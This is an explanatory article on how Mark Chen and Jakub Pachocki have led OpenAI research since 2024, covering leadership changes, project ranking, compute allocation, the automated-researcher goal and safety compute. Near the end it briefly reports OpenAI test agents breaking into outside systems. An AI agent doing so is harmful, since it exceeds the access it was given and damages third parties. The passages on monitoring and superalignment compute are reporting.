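# Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki's leadership of OpenAI research since 2024

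## How did Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki come to lead OpenAI's research?

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, run the company's research together. Broadly, Chen builds and manages the research teams, and Pachocki sets their long-term technical direction. They have shared the leadership since 25 September 2024, when three senior executives announced within hours of one another that they were leaving. Pachocki had been chief scientist since May 2024. Chen became senior vice president of research in the September reshuffle and chief research officer in March 2025.

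OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later added a for-profit arm, which employed the staff and took investors' money. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had lost trust in his candour (Meyer and Goldman, 2024, *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention*). He returned to the job five days later. Over the next ten months many of OpenAI's research leaders left, and Chen and Pachocki moved up to fill their positions.

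### Pachocki succeeds Sutskever

The post of chief scientist, held by co-founder Ilya Sutskever, fell vacant first. Sutskever had played a key part in the move against Altman, according to reports that Bitter summarises in *All the top OpenAI figures who have left since the 2023 attempt*. On 14 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a message from Altman to staff announcing Sutskever's departure and Pachocki's appointment. Altman praised Pachocki warmly but explained the choice only briefly, saying he had "run many of our most important projects". The same month, OpenAI dissolved a team Sutskever had co-led that worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values that people intend.

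Pachocki, who holds a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI in 2017. He led work on OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. As director of research, he then led the development of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. Training such a model begins with pre-training, the broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. OpenAI also credits Pachocki with turning the company towards scale, roughly the bet that bigger models trained with more compute would keep getting better. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, used to train, test and run AI models.

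Pachocki's other major line of work was reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates the breakthrough to mid-2023, when an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave him confidence that such training would scale. He and his colleague Szymon Sidor spent that night at the office, thinking, by his account, less about benchmark scores than about the prospect of machines meaningfully smarter than people within their lifetimes.

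That is one participant's memory, written down three years later, but it fits the order of events. OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model when Pachocki became chief scientist, and the May announcement mentioned only his research in large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

### Three departures in one day

o1 was less than two weeks old when Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Altman on the morning of Wednesday 25 September that she was leaving. She told the public a few hours later. Murati had spent six and a half years at the company and had served as interim chief executive for a few days during the 2023 crisis. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* credits her with a key role in delivering ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E.

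Later that day Altman announced that Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph were also leaving. McGrew, who had been at OpenAI since 2017, headed the research organisation as chief research officer, a title he had held only since August, according to the LinkedIn page Bitter consulted. Zoph was a vice president of research and ran post-training, the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. He had joined shortly before the launch of ChatGPT and had built the post-training team from scratch with John Schulman, another co-founder, and others.

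In a note to staff that he also posted on X, Altman explained why all three were leaving at once. He wrote that they had decided "independently of each other and amicably", but that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce the departures together and hand over to the next generation of leaders at the same time. He acknowledged that such an abrupt change was not natural and gave Murati's reasons for it: there is never a good time, a slower exit would have leaked, and she wanted to leave while OpenAI was doing well.

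*OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Resigns in Top Management Shuffle* (Li, 2024) gives the fullest account of the new arrangement. Chen, until then a vice president of research, would become senior vice president and lead the research organisation "in partnership with" Pachocki. Both would report directly to Altman, the chief executive, as would the heads of product, engineering, information security and a new "mission alignment" function. Altman's note did not name a new chief technology officer. He added that, after spending most of the past year on the non-technical side of the company, he looked forward to spending most of his time on technology and products.

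This note is probably the source of a common mistake, that Pachocki became chief scientist in September. Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* cited Altman's post in reporting that he "will become chief scientist", and later accounts have repeated the date. OpenAI's May announcement shows that he had already held the job for four months. The note was easy to misread because it listed his existing title among several new ones. The Associated Press story *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024) likewise counted six people taking new roles. If those are the six who were to report to Altman, the count is too high, because by Li's account the heads of product and engineering were continuing in their jobs and the head of information security had long been doing that job.

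The announcement was sudden, but the handover was more gradual. McGrew said he would stay for two more months while Chen took over the research team, and Murati also stayed on for a transition. All three gave personal reasons for leaving. McGrew wanted a break and called o1 the best possible capstone to his work, Zoph wrote about the next phase of his career, and Murati wanted time for her own exploration. Murati and Zoph soon co-founded a new AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. This is consistent with Altman's statement that they had each decided independently to leave, but it is a reason to treat that statement with some caution.

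### How the press read the exits

Reporters mostly focused on more than the personal reasons for the departures. *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams* (Hetzner, 2024) described Altman as scrambling for an explanation. Axios wrote that the departures revived questions left over from his 2023 firing, including whether new investment would move the company further from its nonprofit origins.

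Meyer and Goldman made the most developed case. OpenAI was then reportedly raising $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, and it was preparing a structure in which the nonprofit's board would no longer control the for-profit arm. They argued that investors would probably prefer leaders who had no association with the attempt to remove Altman, and that Murati's exit completed the departure of those who did. Her role in the attempt was disputed at the time. The New York Times had reported that she complained to the board about Altman's management, but she denied it. Court documents have since lent support to the newspaper's report. According to Neowin, they describe her as a core source of the evidence behind the board's decision.

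This account only partly explains how the research leadership changed hands, though. Meyer and Goldman did not link the 2023 crisis to Zoph or to McGrew, whose job Chen took over. Both new research leaders had also joined OpenAI years before ChatGPT, so they did not fit Meyer and Goldman's description of a leadership increasingly made up of people hired after the crisis, with backgrounds in large technology companies. That description may have been true of the company as a whole, which by their estimate from LinkedIn data had grown from about 750 employees to at least 3,500 in ten months.

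The departure of other senior staff probably did as much as anything to open the top research jobs to Chen and Pachocki. Besides Sutskever and the three who left in September, OpenAI lost Andrej Karpathy, a founding research scientist, in February 2024 and Schulman in August. By the end of September, only two of the eleven co-founders were still working there full-time. Few people with comparable seniority in research remained, though Altman might have chosen Chen and Pachocki even if more had stayed.

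### Chen's route to chief research officer

Before joining OpenAI in 2018, Chen was a quantitative trader at several firms, including Jane Street Capital, where he built machine-learning algorithms for trading equities and futures. According to an MIT Technology Review speaker biography written before his promotion, he worked on Image GPT, which applied the method behind the GPT language models to images, and led the team that created DALL·E. He also led the development of Codex, a model that writes computer code, and then the team that gave GPT-4 the ability to take in images. When the biography was written, he was head of frontiers research, responsible for reasoning research and for models that handle several kinds of data. He and Pachocki had therefore both worked on reasoning models before they shared the leadership.

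The biography lists a bachelor's degree for Chen in mathematics with computer science from MIT, class of 2012, and Chen also says he attended MIT. Some online profiles list degrees from Caltech and New York University instead, but these appear to be wrong.

His second promotion came on 24 March 2025, when Altman announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Chen had "stepped into an expanded role" as chief research officer. McGrew had previously held that title, and no one received it in the September reshuffle. The role made Chen responsible for scientific progress, for pushing the frontier "in capability and safety", and for integrating research tightly with product development so that results would reach users faster. Altman tied this to the company's growth, since its products by then had hundreds of millions of users.

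Chen was now responsible for capability, safety and speed to market, so he had to weigh them against each other. The announcement did not cover how he should do so, or which safety teams, if any, would report to him. It also did not mention Pachocki, whose position remained the same.

The same announcement put Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, in charge of day-to-day business. Altman would concentrate on research and products, according to The Verge's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as Sam Altman pivots to technical focus*. He had announced a similar plan six months earlier. So when Chen received his larger title, Altman also planned to be more involved in research, at least for a while.

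### Changes since 2025

Both men kept their posts through the upheavals of 2026. Chen was still chief research officer in July, and Pachocki signed his September essay as chief scientist.

Of the three who left in 2024, Zoph came back, though not to his old work. In January 2026 he and two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, moved from Thinking Machines to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) presented the move as part of a cutthroat struggle for talent. Zoph was to report to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). The company soon put him in charge of selling AI to businesses. He left after five months, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. In August Google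 announced that he would join as a vice president of research, working on its Gemini models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026).

In June 2026, Chen announced that Noam Shazeer would join OpenAI from Google as head of architecture research, as 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reported. Shazeer had helped lead the development of Gemini and had co-invented the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models.

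Chen's responsibilities grew the following month. He told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). Glaese reports to Chen, according to the newsletter aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, so the change put the safety teams under him.

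Chen and Pachocki's own reporting line is less clear. Both were to report to Altman from September 2024, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change. But in late March 2026 Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres, as Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. By August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken control of all four arms of the company, according to a Verge discussion, *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*. It lists Codex (by now the name of a coding product), the enterprise business and the consumer side. These are all product lines, so Brockman's control of them need not mean that Chen and Pachocki now report to him.

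## How do they divide the work and decide what to pursue?

Chen and Pachocki's roles overlap more than their titles suggest. In the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (Core Memory, December 2025), Chen described his job as working out the research organisation's priorities and answering for how well it carries them out. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that he and Pachocki shape the direction together and that he also decides which projects get compute. In the interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (Latent Space, June 2026), he said that in many ways the two of them "jointly manage the research efforts".

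Some of the work is clearly Chen's, above all managing people. He told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had declined. He does not match Meta's offers. He tries to keep a few key people rather than everyone, and relies on OpenAI's ability to train new ones. Chen also helps coach the American team for the international programming olympiad. In both jobs, he sees much of the work as keeping up morale, through a contestant's bad hours or a researcher's bad months.

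Pachocki mostly says where the research should lead. His September 2026 essay lists three "north stars" he had set out with Altman: building an automated AI researcher, delivering the scientific and economic benefits of very intelligent machines, and giving everyone a personal AGI (an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, when he was asked in April 2026 how he oversees researchers under competitive pressure, he talked about good experiments and being honest about whether a project is making progress.

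The division was visible in September 2026, when Pachocki published his essay on where AI is heading and Chen answered a reporter's questions about OpenAI test agents that had broken into outside systems. Chen called the break-ins accidents that happened on his watch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of that interview.

### Ranking 300 projects

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review all of OpenAI's research projects together. Chen told Core Memory that they start from a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one as well as they can, and then rank them. They then convey these priorities to the research staff, about 500 people in a company of thousands, both in words and through the compute each project gets.

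Chen's reason for ranking is that an organisation of this size needs to know its core priorities. His figures imply fewer than two people per project, so the staff could easily scatter across ideas that each look sensible on their own. Pachocki shares this worry. He said in April that OpenAI could always use its compute to speed up many small projects slightly, but would then risk failing at what matters most.

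Some researchers try to get around the ranking by making backroom deals for GPUs, Chen said. He finds it hardest to tell a team that OpenAI can't fund its project right now, but he thinks refusing is good leadership. In his view, leaders should make clear which kinds of results move the research programme forward, and other work has to be "clearly number two".

Pachocki has been more specific about what makes a project a high priority. According to The Transcript Desk, he first looks at the empirical evidence and whether the experiments are rigorous. Then he asks whether researchers understand the method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it. He calls this step "regularization", after the techniques that stop a model from fitting the quirks of its training data. A trick that raises one score would do badly on these questions.

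It is hard to say how well two people can judge 300 projects. Ten minutes on each would take them 50 hours, so they presumably rely heavily on what research managers tell them. Those managers have a larger role in the account Chen gave Latent Space in June 2026. Asked about the 300 projects, he said OpenAI was concentrating its bets. He named pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment together with post-training as the three main areas of research. He said each organisation ties three to five bets into the main roadmap, and the leadership gives these large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools to use on whatever they believe in. If those three areas are the whole list, OpenAI has nine to fifteen main bets. Chen did not say whether he and Pachocki still rank everything else.

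Chen wants the high-level roadmap to stay stable because people need to see a path to what they are building. The order of the steps and the resources for each can change, and the two leaders have to reconsider both when they make their regular decisions about compute. By Chen's account, many parts of the core roadmap began with one researcher's conviction, without direction from above. OpenAI tends to promote people who have done outstanding research to manager, so their staff take their views seriously, but Chen said a researcher with hard evidence can prove them wrong.

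### New methods before benchmarks

Chen says that OpenAI does not try to replicate other laboratories' results or catch up with them on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. An incremental update might put a company ahead for a few weeks or months, but a company that finds the next basic method can shape how that method develops and will understand the related research questions sooner. For this reason, he told Core Memory, OpenAI uses more compute for exploratory research, or experiments to find new methods, than for training the finished models.

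Benchmarks can also be misleading because of how models are trained. In a16z's joint interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), either Chen or Pachocki (the published transcript mixes up the speakers) explained that reinforcement learning can turn a model into an expert in a chosen field. The model then scores extremely well on tests in that field without becoming equally good at other things. Chen told Latent Space that the people who write OpenAI's tests should be separate from the people who improve its models, so that the test writers have an incentive to make the tests hard. He and Pachocki help decide what new tests should measure. When they notice a capability that the models lack, someone has to build a test for it before researchers can tell whether a model has it.

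Chen still pays attention to competitors. A few days after Google released Gemini 3, he told Core Memory that OpenAI had internal models that performed at the same level and would release them soon. He also said twice that he hates losing.

Competition matters a good deal to what Chen and Pachocki pursue, even if a rival's latest score does not. Pachocki uses it to justify the direction of the research itself. OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work that produces better AI systems, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He says OpenAI began to orient its research around a few very scalable directions around 2017 for a similar reason, believing that it could not otherwise stay at the frontier or influence the effects of AGI.

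### Research in a company that sells products

Chen says OpenAI is still a pure AI research company at its core, despite its many products. He thinks chasing profit directly is a trap, because a company that does the best research will easily make money from it.

In April, Pachocki said that ChatGPT, though an explosive success in 2023, did not represent everything the technology could do. Most of OpenAI's research, he said, was about what would come next, and it became increasingly separate from short-term product strategy. He used this to explain why Anthropic, a rival AI company, had done so well with coding tools. OpenAI had been working on coding products too, but it treated them as secondary, which did not reflect its researchers' priorities. He described the company's recent focus on coding as a way of finally deploying what research had already built. If he is right, the separation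 protected the research but also made OpenAI slower to sell some of its results.

The separation was never complete. Chen's job since March 2025 has included tying research closely to product development, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, shows what this can involve. Until then, users had to choose between models that answered at once and models that thought for a long time. Chen and Pachocki told a16z that researchers worked on predicting how much thinking each request needed, so that users would no longer have to choose.

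By 2026, researchers were using OpenAI's models for so much of their work that the quality of the latest one partly determined how fast they could work. Pachocki said that a research leader normally tries not to focus too much on immediate quality, and that he was having to rewire his intuitions. He said that balancing the next model against long-term projects is something "Mark and I spend a lot of time on". Because a better model now helps both customers and researchers, it is harder to tell whether a given piece of short-term work is a concession to the product side.

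### The bet on reasoning models

Chen's favourite example of an unpopular bet is reasoning. Pre-training followed by post-training was working very well at the time, and even people inside OpenAI asked why they should do something else. Chen credits Pachocki, Sutskever and others with the conviction to push ahead, and he told Latent Space that it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea.

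Mathematics gave the researchers a target. Its problems can be as hard as anyone likes and still have definite answers, so it is fairly easy to check whether a model has solved one. Pachocki recalled that the models at first could not solve even simple problems, and later solved those but failed at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The gap was obvious and measurable. He also thought the work should go in order, with a model first learning to reason in its own words, then to use tools, then to see, and eventually to control a physical body.

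The bet on reasoning clearly succeeded. Chen was right that reasoning later came to seem obvious, and the bet fits the rule of looking for the next method. It is weaker evidence of how he and Pachocki now run research, because the first convincing results came in mid-2023, more than a year before they took charge together. The example was also chosen in hindsight, and one famous success isn't enough to establish how often OpenAI's unpopular bets succeed. Chen says failed bets are still useful because teams write up what they learned.

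### The return to pre-training

OpenAI decided to put new effort into pre-training while Chen and Pachocki were in charge of research. In December 2025 Chen said that the two of them had spent the previous half year "supercharging" this work. They had put together what he called a superstar team and were building up OpenAI's "muscle" in pre-training, which suggests that it had weakened. As a result, he said, OpenAI could easily compete with Gemini 3 on pre-training.

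Chen strongly disagrees with the idea that pre-training is finished. He told Latent Space that people had announced its end many times, and that each time better engineering or a new research idea got past the bottleneck. He trusts scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add compute and data. By his count, these have held over almost ten orders of magnitude, a range of nearly ten billion to one. McGrew, his predecessor as head of research, was less optimistic about pre-training. He expected it to run into diminishing returns while reasoning defined 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*.

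A long record does not guarantee that the pattern will continue, but there is some evidence that the work paid off. Pachocki, who is not a neutral judge, wrote in September 2026 that improved pre-training had made the models much smarter even when they did not write out their reasoning.

This choice doesn't fit well with Chen's rule about looking for the next paradigm, because pre-training is the oldest part of training and he measured the new effort's success against a Google model. It fits Pachocki's questions much better, since pre-training scales and everything else builds on it. Reasoning models also depend on the knowledge they gain in pre-training, so neglecting it would probably have held them back.

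### The automated researcher

Chen and Pachocki told a16z in September 2025 that the main target of their research was an automated researcher, an AI system that could carry out research projects largely by itself. They thought a lot about automating their own work, but because that could become self-referential, they also wanted the system to make progress in other sciences. They proposed to measure progress by how long a model could keep reasoning usefully, which was then perhaps one to five hours. That autumn OpenAI announced plans for an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

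Pachocki distinguishes the two by how long the system can work alone and how precisely someone must specify the task. An intern could try out a specific idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation differently. He did not expect any system in 2026 to be able to act on an instruction like "Go solve alignment".

Because of this goal, OpenAI has already given other work lower priority, including mathematics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more. It has chosen not to, because he and his colleagues consider recursive self-improvement and automating alignment research more urgent. This is a sacrifice, since mathematics had guided the work on reasoning for years, and in April Pachocki was still saying that mathematical skill carries over to AI research. The ranking is meant to lead to such choices, with the leaders turning down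 work that would probably succeed for work they think matters more.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post an unusually detailed picture of how far a leading AI company had automated its research.

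OpenAI's research organisation uses agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. By mid-August, it was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, presented the 3.1 figure alongside Pachocki's call for the industry to slow down, published the same day.

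The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, and they can run for hours without achieving much. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had grown significantly too. It expects research as a whole to speed up by less than one might infer from these numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) remarked that heavy use of agents took off at OpenAI in 2026, as it did for nearly everyone else.

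Success rates are better evidence, and OpenAI reports that they generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged only the tasks whose outcome it could establish. Over the last six months, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That fits OpenAI's definition, since an intern works under direction, but it doesn't strongly support the claim about tasks lasting several days. OpenAI also set the goal, chose the definition and measured the results. I am therefore a little cautious about the announcement, though the growth in what agents can do for researchers looks real.

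Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. Agents have made much less progress on the kind of work that Chen and Pachocki do in their spreadsheet. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August, when people still decided which ideas to pursue.

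## How do they share out computing power?

Most AI research ideas have to be tested on GPUs, so a project that gets little compute will move slowly even if Chen and Pachocki praise it. How they allocate compute is therefore better evidence of their priorities than what they say in interviews. OpenAI doesn't publish the allocation, so outsiders have to rely on statements from the two men and their colleagues, and on an estimate of what the company spent in 2024.

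### Why compute is scarce

Chen described the shortage of compute in September 2025 to guests of an investment firm, in a session released as *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit* (2025). He said he could use three times as much compute immediately and ten times as much within about two weeks. He thinks the competition for compute and energy matters more than the better-publicised competition for star researchers, because even excellent researchers can't be productive with less compute than their competitors. Money alone doesn't end the shortage quickly, because data centres take a long time to build and a missing turbine or cooling part can delay the whole project.

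OpenAI projected that it would spend about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Chen put the research staff at 400 to 500 that year, which works out to roughly $20 million of compute per researcher. Small gains in efficiency are therefore worth a lot. Chen told Core Memory that a laboratory has already lost if it ranks scientists above engineers, since much of the work on a big model is making its GPU code a few per cent faster.

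In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki explains why OpenAI wants so much compute. He thinks progress in machine intelligence comes mainly from growing computing power. By his account, OpenAI became convinced of this around 2017, when several different projects kept improving as researchers scaled them up. These included programs that learned by playing against themselves, robotics work, and a language model that preceded GPT. The company then sought far more compute than it had originally planned to use.

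Pachocki sees new algorithms as secondary, largely discoveries that researchers make on the way to larger scale. He writes that meaningful advances in algorithms tend to go together with access to compute. If he is right, a laboratory that spreads its compute thinly trains weaker models and also finds fewer new methods, which is the case for concentrating on a few directions that scale.

The correlation is plausible, but it doesn't establish that compute produces the ideas. Labs with the most compute also attract the best researchers, and investors pay for more compute at labs that have already made discoveries. Anthropic's work on coding fits the theory less well. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models until January 2026, was impressed by what Anthropic had achieved there with less compute and a smaller team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says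 Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

### Budgets and refusals

OpenAI reserves a large part of its compute for the methods that Pachocki and his colleagues think scale best. In an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he described this as a discipline the company had adopted and admitted that it isn't always the most efficient allocation. He accepts the inefficiency to keep small projects from crowding out the main ones.

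Chen has to deal with the people who make the requests. His interviewer at Core Memory compared the job to the meeting that picks a newspaper's front page, where everyone has spent weeks on a story and believes it is the most important. Chen agreed that it was difficult. He had earlier mentioned backroom deals for GPUs, but he didn't say how often they succeed.

By June 2026 he wanted more control over the large allocations and less over the small ones. He told Latent Space that OpenAI was trying to be somewhat more directive about compute, but that he doesn't like to micromanage his managers. They are allowed to use their flexible pools to adjust the amounts leadership sets, so some of the old dealing is now officially permitted. A researcher with an unusual idea still has to find a manager who believes in it.

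Chen also said in June that there were probably not many big new bets left to make. He expects models to do more of the innovation, leaving people only a short time to find the remaining ideas. That belief makes it easier to refuse a project that might produce results in five years.

### How much goes to exploration

Chen makes the surprising claim that exploratory research takes more compute than training the finished models. An estimate for 2024 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, offers a partial check.

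Epoch started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. The documents listed the year's spending as $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for running models for users. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch combined them into a total of $5 billion for research and development.

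Epoch then estimated how much of this went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. The window is shifted later to allow for the time between a model's training and its release. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For the other models, it estimated the number of calculations in the training run and converted that into a cost.

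The final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The exact figure is uncertain, but the share is small under a fairly wide range of assumptions. GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $130 million using all the low assumptions and about $1.2 billion using all the high ones, which is still less than a quarter of the total. Changing Epoch's guess of two years to one would raise the overall share only to about 12%, and changing it to three would lower it to about 8%.

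A follow-up suggests that OpenAI was not unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied much the same method to two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending, not of calculations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while people fix bugs. If OpenAI's experiments were half as efficient as its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of the calculations.

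So Chen's claim fits the 2024 numbers if "exploration" is defined very broadly, as everything except the final runs. The other 90% includes trial runs for particular products, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI trained but never released. Epoch's estimate can't separate a trial run for GPT-4.5 from a search for an entirely new method.

It also gives little information about the period since late September 2024, when Chen and Pachocki began leading research together. The documents Epoch relied on contained only projections for the final quarter of that year. Spending on research and development compute was set to grow from $5 billion to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the share left for experiments may have risen. But Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and Chen and Pachocki had put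 new effort into pre-training, so the share could well have fallen again in 2026.

### Does ChatGPT crowd out long-term research?

Some of Chen's own researchers have described the allocation differently. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing ten current and former employees, that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the report, as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

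Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little compute to test their ideas properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and Chen's old project DALL·E felt neglected. A former senior employee said that anyone outside the main projects felt like "a second-class citizen".

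In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude got better at writing code.

Chen rejected the report's account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. He added that releasing products improves the science because researchers get feedback faster.

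This claim goes further than what Chen had told Core Memory two months earlier. According to Epoch's figures, OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, including the cost of serving users, and about $4.5 billion of that went to research and development other than final runs. For most compute to have gone to foundational research, it would have had to take up about three quarters of the $4.5 billion if Chen meant all compute, or a little over half if he meant only compute for research and development. Either is possible, particularly if he counts most work on future language models as foundational.

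Tworek's departure is the best-documented case in the dispute. He had spent nearly seven years at OpenAI and was part of the core group behind its first reasoning models. He announced on 5 January 2026 that he was leaving, and told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Later that month, he gave a fuller explanation in Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), saying that OpenAI and the other large AI companies had become more conservative.

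In that interview he blamed several things besides ChatGPT. The race for the best model forces companies to keep showing strength, partly to justify what they spend on GPUs. Teams have fixed responsibilities, which makes research that spans several teams difficult. Pay is so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. Most of this would apply to any large AI laboratory, whoever ran its research.

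Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership turned down his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

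Pachocki gave his view that spring, without mentioning Tworek. He agreed that continual learning is the goal but was "a little confused" by the new laboratories devoted to it. Language models can already learn from examples and instructions in their context, the text they are currently working with. He sees this ability as the reason to scale up GPT models at all, and reinforcement learning as a way to improve it. However, a model normally loses what it learns this way once the context is gone, because its internal parameters don't change. The disagreement is largely about whether learning in context can be extended far enough or whether researchers need a different method. Tworek considers new architectures more interesting than further improvements to the Transformer.

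Nobody can yet say who was right about the science, but the case shows that commercial pressure isn't the only reason OpenAI refuses requests for compute. Pachocki would probably have favoured language models even without ChatGPT, because he thinks progress comes from concentrating on what scales. The refusal is still hard to reconcile with Chen's favourite example, the unpopular bet on reasoning. Tworek had helped make that bet work, but he didn't get the same support for his next one.

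The Financial Times linked two other departures to the change in strategy, but they are weaker evidence about compute because the complaints were about the product's influence, not a shortage of GPUs. Two people said Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham had suggested that his team was drifting from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

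The employees' main complaint was that work outside language models got too little computing power, while Chen replied that long-term work got the most. Both would be true if OpenAI's long-term research is mostly about language models, as Pachocki's reasoning suggests. The complaint is credible because current as well as former staff made it, and Chen's published answer didn't address it directly. His remarks in June about concentrating OpenAI's bets also support the complaint.

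### Compute for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

The team doesn't seem to have received anything close to that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and that the leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for GPUs. Leike resigned that month, days after Sutskever, and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. He also said that OpenAI had let safety "take a backseat to shiny products", as O'Brien reported. By August nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI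 researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). That left fewer people to use whatever compute was available.

Neither Chen nor Pachocki led research when OpenAI made the promise. Pachocki became chief scientist in the month the company dissolved the team, after most of the damage was done.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's test agents had broken into outside systems, Chen told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Media Monitor's summary of the interview, *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026). OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, whereas it previously monitored only deployed models.

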